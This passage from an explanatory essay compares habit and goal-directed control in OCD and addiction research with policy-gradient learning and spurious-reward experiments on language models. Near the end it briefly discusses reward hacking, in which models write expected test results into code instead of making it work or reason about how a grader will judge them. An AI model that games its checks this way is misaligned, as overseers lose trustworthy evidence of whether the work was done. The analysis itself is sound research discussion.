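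The slips could result from either a strong habit or weak control. Suppose that in healthy people the habit adds 1.8 to the drive to press for a devalued fruit, and the goal of saving points subtracts 2.2. The total is −0.4, which the softmax rule turns into a 40% chance of pressing. If the habit adds 2.8 instead, the chance rises to 65%, close to that of the patients. The chance is also 65% if the habit still adds 1.8 but the goal subtracts only 1.2.

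Gillan and colleagues state that their data do not imply exaggerated habit formation in OCD, and they attribute the slips to poor goal-directed control. Most of the patients were taking medication, so the drugs may have affected the results.

### Pressing to avoid a shock that cannot come

Compulsions usually serve to avoid something bad, but the fruit game rewarded people with points. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues therefore gave 25 patients and 25 healthy people the pedal task described earlier. In that task, signals warn of a shock to one wrist or the other, and the experimenters later disconnect one wrist.

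After brief training, patients and healthy people could both hold back unnecessary presses. After overtraining, patients made more of them than healthy people did, and those who pressed more reported a stronger urge to press. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought a shock was, or in their skin's response to the signals, a measure of arousal. So fear of the disconnected electrode probably does not explain the patients' extra presses.

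This is the best laboratory evidence that practice itself makes patients more habitual. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that the brief training consisted of three trials per signal and the overtraining of another 30. In that paper's own shock experiment, practice made no such difference in healthy people. A repetition model could produce this pattern even if patients learned no faster than healthy people. Habit strength would grow in both groups, but only patients would fail to override it. Tiredness is another possible explanation, because the second test came later, when patients might have found it harder to hold back.

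The same laboratory repeated the task in a brain scanner with 37 new patients and 33 healthy people (*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*). Everyone had 40 training trials for each signal. Patients again pressed more than healthy people to avoid the disconnected shock, but only 15 of the 37 pressed for it at all. The study counted a patient as habitual after a single unnecessary press, so most patients did not show the habit even by this generous standard.

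Those 15 patients had more activity in the caudate than the other 22. The caudate corresponds to the dorsomedial striatum in rats, which is necessary for goal-directed control. The study reported no difference in the putamen, which corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum and is necessary for habits. The study concluded that the patients' habits may come from a fault in goal-directed control. *Failure Modes of the Will*, an editorial on the study, says it is reasonable to interpret the extra activity as a futile effort to override a habit. If so, the scans cannot show whether the effort failed because it was weak or because the habit was strong.

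### Knowing better

Patients in the fruit game lacked knowledge of outcomes, but those in the shock experiments knew the outcomes and pressed anyway. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found the same gap between knowledge and behaviour in a study of 27 patients and 27 healthy people. When an action became less necessary for getting the outcome, patients correctly reported how much it mattered but still responded more than healthy people.

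This is hard to explain on a purely cognitive account, in which compulsions follow from false beliefs. It fits the habit account, but it could also arise because patients have trouble turning accurate beliefs into choices, even without a competing habit.

Gillan and Robbins describe an experiment in which habits could not form because no action led repeatedly to the same outcome. On each trial, people chose between two wheels that showed points and the probability of winning them. Healthy people considered how much they would regret each choice if the other wheel turned out better. People with OCD did this less, although they followed the wheels' average payoffs just as closely and felt more regret after bad results. Planning therefore seems to be weak in OCD even without a habit to cause it.

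Evidence from the general population also links compulsion to weak planning. In 2016 Gillan and colleagues had people play an online game like the one described earlier, in which choices reveal whether someone is planning. According to the review *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, reduced planning was linked most specifically to compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, and less to anxious depression or social withdrawal. Weak planning might contribute to these symptoms or result from them, since a person distracted by intrusive thoughts may plan badly.

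Some researchers have used this kind of game to look for stronger habits in patients. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* reports that people with OCD showed more habitual learning than healthy people when they could win money, especially those with more severe compulsions. The two groups did not differ when they could lose money. But "habitual" here means model-free, so the measure would not detect a habit that grew without reward.

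The weight on past choices in a fitted model would be a more direct measure, but the repetition account is compatible with a high, normal or low weight in patients. If patients form every habit unusually fast, the weight should be high even in a game with slot machines. If their compulsions are strong only because they have performed them thousands of times, the weight could be normal or even low in an unfamiliar game. A low weight would then be evidence against a general tendency to form habits quickly, but it would not show how washing became compulsive.

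### A month of finger sequences

Most of these studies inferred strong habits from a failure to withhold a response. Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, instead measured directly how a practised action becomes automatic. For a month, 32 patients and 33 healthy people practised two sequences of six finger movements on a smartphone. They had to perform each sequence correctly at least 1,200 times, far more practice than in the fruit or shock tasks.

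Patients performed the movements more slowly than healthy people at first, but they improved at a similar rate and ended at about the same speed, between 1.7 and 1.8 seconds per sequence. These results supported neither of Banca and colleagues' predictions, which were that patients would learn the movements poorly at first and then become automatic faster than healthy people.

To measure automaticity, the team compared the five pauses between key presses in each performance with those in the one before, and added up the differences. A person whose timing never changes would score zero. The score C fell with the number of performances n roughly as

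C(n) = C₀ + C_L × e^(−n/n_C)

where C₀ is the final score, C_L is the total improvement, and a larger n_C means slower progress. For the sequence that earned points every time, the typical (median) n_C was 142 in healthy people and 198 in patients. With the other typical values, these give scores after 200 performances of about 0.63 seconds for healthy people and 0.99 seconds for patients. By the end of training both were at about 0.3 seconds.

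This counts against the idea that people with OCD form habits unusually fast, at least for finger movements. One of the study's reviewers, whose comments appear with the preprint *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, argued that the sequences might be skills rather than habits. The team replied that researchers do not agree on where skill ends and habit begins. Still, the automaticity measure reflects how consistently people perform a sequence, not whether a situation makes them start it.

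Later tests examined which sequence people would choose to start. When another sequence paid more, both patients and healthy people abandoned the familiar one. When the pay was about equal and the alternative was any three key presses, patients chose the longer, familiar sequence more often than healthy people did. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a similar test without pay found no difference between the groups.

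Banca and colleagues suggest that a practised sequence may acquire value, for instance by relieving anxiety. The repetition model can explain a preference for the practised sequence without any such value, but it cannot easily explain why the preference was stronger in patients. Patients did practise more, with a median of 130 sessions against 122, but after more than a thousand performances the habit strengths of both groups would be close to their maximum. To explain the difference, either habit would have to influence patients' choices more strongly, or the sequence would have to be worth more to them. Asking people how much they liked each sequence could help to distinguish between these explanations, since practice in Nebe and colleagues' experiment changed what people chose without changing what they liked.

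### Why wash ten times in a row?

A habit can explain why someone starts washing at the sink, but less obviously why they wash again as soon as they finish. *From Thought to Action*, a review, describes an alternative in which cues of danger motivate a person to wash or check, and the action fails to switch the motivation off. The person therefore repeats an action whose outcome they value too highly. The review also notes that a habit should free people to think about something else, whereas people with OCD have trouble learning a sequence while doing another task.

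The repetition model could account for the repeats if having just washed counts as a separate situation. Someone who often washes a second time would then strengthen the link between finishing one wash and starting the next. The first few repeats would still need another explanation, such as a feeling of not being clean yet. The two accounts could therefore describe different stages of the same compulsion. If a treatment removed the feeling, the washing should stop on the motivational account. On the repetition account, it should continue for a while if the compulsion is old, but not if it is recent.

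### Does the same theory fit addiction?

The habit theory of addiction has to explain why people often seek drugs in ways that are not automatic. Someone whose usual dealer has disappeared may borrow money, travel across a city and talk a stranger into helping. They have never taken these steps in this order, so neither a habit strength nor a cached value could exist for the sequence. A habit could explain why a smoker lights a cigarette without noticing, but this kind of search needs planning.

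The psychologist Lee Hogarth, a critic of the habit theory, argues that drug choice is mostly goal-directed and that people choose drugs more when their mood is low. On this view, a drink is worth more to someone who expects it to relieve their distress, just as food is worth more to a hungry rat. The person may choose to drink even knowing that it will make tomorrow worse. This looks compulsive to an observer who considers only the harm.

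Devaluation should distinguish the two theories, but drugs are difficult to devalue. A smoker who has just smoked enough may still want cigarettes for later, much like the volunteers who had eaten their fill of a snack.

An action that persists even after its outcome has been completely devalued may not be a habit. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) demonstrates this with simulated rats that choose only by planning, without habit strengths or cached values. Like the agents of Schwöbel and colleagues, these rats sort their experiences into contexts and assume that what happens in one may not happen in another. If a rat falls ill after eating pellets in its home cage, it may conclude that pellets cause illness there, and keep pressing the lever in the lever box.

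In the simulation, the pleasure of a pellet is worth 1 and illness is worth −3. If q is the probability that the rat gives to falling ill from pellets in the lever box, eating one there is worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−3) = 1 − 4q

The rat should therefore keep pressing as long as q is below a quarter. Rats that fell ill where they had learned to press pressed less, while those that fell ill elsewhere pressed as much as rats that had never linked pellets with illness. The simulated rats could also refuse pellets given to them directly and still press the lever. Researchers usually take this combination as proof that the rat knows the food is bad and presses out of habit.

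Garrett and colleagues argue that their account fits several features of drug abuse that are hard to explain with habits, including craving, planned drug seeking and relapse. A person who stops using a drug in a clinic may learn that they can do without it there. Back home, in the old context, they may want the drug and plan how to get it. The simulations show that planning can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in people who use drugs.

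Repetition may still explain part of addiction. Taking a drug involves small actions, such as reaching for a lighter after a meal, that people perform in much the same way thousands of times. Repetition is a more plausible explanation for these actions than for seeking out the drug.

### What would this mean for treatment?

If repetition maintains a compulsion, persuading patients that it is pointless should help little, since many already know this. They would need to stop performing it in the situations that trigger it. In exposure with response prevention, an established treatment for OCD, patients face a trigger, such as a dirty door handle, and refrain from the compulsion.

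In the repetition model, with a learning rate of 0.01, a habit strength of 0.95 would fall to 0.5 after the patient did something else 64 times in a row. If the patient gives in half the time, the strength settles at around 0.5 however long the treatment lasts.

The case for having patients practise a competing response, such as clasping their hands, depends on whether a habit weakens when the person does something else. In Miller and colleagues' version of the model it does, and sitting still can count as an action, so it weakens the old habit as much as clasping the hands does. In Collins's version it does not, so refraining would leave the old habit as strong as before, and the patient would need a competing response strong enough to outweigh it. Comparing refraining with practising a competing response over the same number of exposures would test which version is right.

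The model also suggests why a change of surroundings can help only temporarily. A patient in hospital has no habit of washing at the hospital's sinks, but the habit linked to the sink at home stays as strong as it was. Garrett and colleagues' account also implies relapse, but because the patient may assume that what they learned in hospital doesn't apply at home. Both accounts imply that people should be treated where their triggers are, so the success of such treatment would not show which account is right.

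Direct evidence that repetition makes compulsions harder to treat comes mainly from animals. Martínez-Rivera, Sánchez-Navarro and colleagues (2020) overtrained rats to avoid a threat, then tried to extinguish the avoidance. They concluded that the long training made the rats' compulsive-like behaviour worse (*Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*). But overtrained rats have also escaped the threat more often, so their extra persistence could come from reward as well as from repetition.

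Banca and colleagues propose that practising new sequences on a phone might itself treat OCD, by giving patients a harmless routine to replace a harmful one. Symptoms improved by an average of 20% in 14 of their 32 patients, stayed the same in 13 and worsened by a similar margin in 5. The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use the app, and OCD symptoms can vary from month to month. Patients who practised more did not improve more, although they should have if the repetitions were responsible.

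## Does a learner trained by reward end up following the reward?

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled pellets learned to press through reward, but no longer seems to follow it. Whether it does depends on what "following the reward" means. The phrase can mean that reward selected the behaviour in the past, that the behaviour changes when the reward changes, or that the learner represents the reward and aims at it. One of these can be true of a learner without the others.

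| What the learner chooses by | Did past reward select the behaviour? | Does the behaviour change when the reward does? | Does the learner aim at reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Not necessarily | Yes, as soon as it knows | Yes |
| Cached values | Yes | Yes, after more experience | It prefers the action with the highest predicted reward |
| An actor's preferences | Yes | Yes, after more experience | No |
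| Habit strengths | Only through another system | No | No |

A value-free habit satisfies only the first claim, and does so indirectly, because in Miller and colleagues' model the goal-directed system usually picks the actions that become habits. The agent as a whole can still follow the reward, but only to the extent that the goal-directed system controls its behaviour.

AI researchers ask the same question about the systems they train. Many of these systems learn by policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of storing a value for each action.

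### Repetition weighted by reward

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B with a softmax over two preferences, θ_A and θ_B, and p is its probability of choosing A. After it takes A and receives a reward R, the simplest policy-gradient rule is

θ_A,new = θ_A + α × R × (1 − p)

θ_B,new = θ_B − α × R × (1 − p)

If it takes B instead, θ_B rises and θ_A falls by α × R × p. The term 1 − p is an action prediction error, since it is 1 for the action taken minus the probability the agent gave it. The rule therefore strengthens what the agent has just done, as a repetition learner would, but multiplies each change by the reward. An action that earns 2 gains twice as much as one that earns 1, and an action that earns nothing gains nothing. (Some methods apply the idea more literally. In Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition as Reinforcement*, a robot that beats its best score immediately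 repeats the same sequence of movements several times.)

Averaging over the agent's two possible choices gives

average change in θ_A = α × p × (1 − p) × (R_A − R_B)

The agent's preference moves towards the action with the higher reward, so on average the agent follows the reward. But the preference moves slowly when one action dominates. If B becomes the better action, an agent that chooses A 98% of the time learns this about 13 times more slowly than an agent that chooses evenly. Long practice can therefore make behaviour persistent even without a store of habit strengths.

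If both actions always give the same reward, the average change in θ_A is zero. With α at 0.1, p at 0.6 and a constant reward of 1, taking A raises θ_A by 0.04 and taking B lowers it by 0.06, and these changes cancel on average because the agent takes A more often. Under the habit rule, a small preference grows on average if the softmax is strong enough.

Even when the average is zero, chance can produce a preference. Starting with no preference, the same agent would typically choose one action about 70% of the time after 100 choices, and which action it favoured would be random.

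### When luck becomes permanent

Many algorithms subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before each update. With a constant reward of 1, each action the agent takes becomes more likely if the baseline is 0, stays equally likely if it is 1, and becomes less likely if it is 2. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls the first pattern committal behaviour and describes an agent with a high baseline as second-guessing itself. An actor-critic learner uses its critic's reward estimate as the baseline, so these changes stop once it has learned to expect the reward. A habit strength has no baseline, so it keeps growing even when the reward is expected.

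*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures how strongly an algorithm commits to an action by how fast the probability of doing anything else shrinks if the agent happens to take that action every time. Under the rule above, B would have a probability of about 0.5% after 1,000 straight choices of A. That probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of choices, which is slow enough that the agent has only about a 3% chance of making the next 1,000 choices without trying B.

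A variant called natural policy gradient commits to an action much faster. After the agent takes A, this variant adds α × R / p to θ_A, so the probability of B shrinks exponentially. If the agent already chooses A 98% of the time, α is 0.1 and A earns 1, the chance that it never tries B again is about 80%, even if B would earn ten times as much. The 2021 paper proves that an algorithm can reliably find the best action only if it responds slowly to repeated choices of a worse one. The choice of baseline can slow the response enough. *Beyond variance reduction* found that natural policy gradient can settle on a worse action even with the baseline that minimises noise, while some larger baselines guarantee that it finds the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the agent's own value estimate as the baseline also works.

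A reward-trained agent can thus end up with a particular behaviour by chance. This resembles the self-sustaining habit described earlier, but the cause is different. The agent with a strong habit can have learned that B is better and still choose A, whereas the policy-gradient agent never learns that B is better.

### Coin-flip rewards for a language model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a much larger learner receives rewards that carry no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised for mathematics. The model wrote 16 answers to each training problem, and each answer earned 1 or 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score after training depended surprisingly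 little on what had earned the reward.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin's bias made little difference either. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, about one group of answers per training step contained any reward, and only that group could change the model.

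When the probability of reward was 0, the model did not change, because every answer scored exactly the average for its group and GRPO had nothing to learn from. The model was still writing about 1,000 answers at every step, and a learner driven by repetition would have strengthened whatever it wrote, so repetition alone did not produce the gains.

The result also failed to generalise. Llama3 and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards other than correctness changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the developers of all the models had finished collecting training data.

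### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to training amplifying a way of reasoning the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code followed by the model's guess at the output, since it could not run code. About 61% of these answers were correct, compared with around 30% of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

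This behaviour has some features of a habit. It depended on the situation, since the model stopped using code when the researchers retold the same problems as a different kind of story. It also grew under random rewards, which gave the model no reason to use code more. Under correct rewards, the share of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so informative rewards could undo a preference that persisted under random ones.

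The researchers also forced answers to begin with a sentence proposing Python. Without any training, this raised the model's score by 15.0 points but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. The gain from format rewards disappeared when only answers without Python could earn them. The MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers remained under the same restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, the rise in code use to 95.6% would have lifted the score from 49% to about 60%, roughly half of the gain.

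Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, so something else has to favour the common behaviour. Shao and colleagues suggest that it is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, which makes eight updates on each batch of answers. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch, clipping ignores pushes further in that direction but keeps pushes back. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so clipping can only affect it after a fall, and then pushes it up. A token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, and clipping then pushes it down.

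With clipping switched off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs still improved greatly by chance. This supports the clipping explanation, but it is not clear why clipping would make common tokens more common, since its push begins only after a token's probability has moved from its starting value, and then moves it back towards that value. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, summarises the objection as the bias being too small to carry a signal.

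### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the gains came from test problems that had leaked into the text the model first learned from. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problems.

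Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliably helping, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that random rewards help the model retrieve answers it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training switches the model from general reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

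Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score, and that training mostly restored the score to its level without the format. Shao and colleagues' own tests support this. Putting a paragraph of Latin filler before each problem raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points to 68.8%, almost as large a gain as training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers of this kind with the officially published scores and found discrepancies.

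Leakage cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found them on newly generated maths problems. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from soon after its developers began adding more task-focused material. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each. When the answers came from the earlier version, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7.

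Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the learner, which fits the idea that training acts on tendencies already present. But nearly all of the 4.5-point average comes from one run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 runs in that condition gained about 0.4 points each. This pattern is closer to the chance drift in the two-action example than to a dependable effect. The 13.7-point average does not depend on a single run.

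Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a later version of the model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in some runs. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23%. Random rewards apparently improve the model only when the prompt elicits something useful for them to strengthen. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the gains as unresolved, since the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

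### Does a trained agent want reward?

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents trained by policy gradient should not generally come to aim at reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If training rewards an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward another way. Turner expects the agent to go for the pizza, because the reward strengthened whatever computations led it to eat pizza.

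The two-action rule shows why reward need not become a goal. The reward R appears in the update but not in the softmax, so the agent can choose well without representing R. The rule doesn't prevent an agent from representing reward, though. A large network could learn how its scorer works, and if acting on that knowledge earned more reward, training would strengthen that behaviour. As long as pizza and reward always come together, training favours neither an agent that aims at pizza nor one that aims at reward. Their rewards differ only when the scoring has a flaw, and then training favours the agent that exploits it.

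*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments to settle the point. Gwern's description clearly fits an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward. A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. The two positions are therefore compatible for simple planners and simple policy-gradient agents. The question remains open for a network that learns to plan through policy-gradient training.

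*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* offers another reply, that an agent whose training has ended only acts, whereas people keep learning while they act. Changing the reward therefore cannot change such an agent's stored preferences, however closely reward shaped them. The agent can still change its behaviour if someone tells it that the scoring has changed, which allows a version of the devaluation test. Researchers could tell a trained model that its usual kind of answer now scores nothing, give it no further training, and see whether it stops giving such answers. If it stopped, it would have to be using some knowledge of the scoring, because a value-free habit would continue.

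Language models also find unintended ways of scoring well, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of making it work. Turner doesn't count this by itself as wanting reward, because a working program would usually have earned the reward too. To meet his definition, the model would have to keep choosing the trick over a working program that earned nothing.

Before answering, some models go further and reason in writing about how a grader will judge their answer. A repetition account does not predict this, since a habit strength contains no information about a grader. These remarks are evidence that the models represent their scoring, which counts against treating them as bundles of habits. They are weaker evidence that the models aim at reward, because a model could have learned to write such remarks from its training text, and the remarks may not determine its answer.

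### Where the comparison with habits fails

A policy network does not track repetition separately. The same weights produce every choice, so it has no arbiter like the one in Miller and colleagues' model, which can suppress a practised response while leaving it intact. Reward also scales every update, and the language model that never received a reward did not change, however much it wrote.

A language model comes closest to value-free learning before reinforcement, when it learns to predict text. Each step raises the probability of the word that came next and lowers the others, which is the two-action rule with R fixed at 1, so no reward is involved. But the model is copying other people's words rather than repeating its own. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to reason in code by seeing many worked examples that did so. If so, the habit came from imitation, and reinforcement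 only made it more common.

Policy gradient can also produce what looks like an effect of repetition in experiments on people. In Nebe and colleagues' points task, a policy-gradient learner would also come to prefer the pentagon to the equally valuable circle, because its preference for a shape rises when the other shape on the screen is usually worse. It would not need to track how often it had chosen either shape. The preference people showed in the task without points is harder to explain this way.
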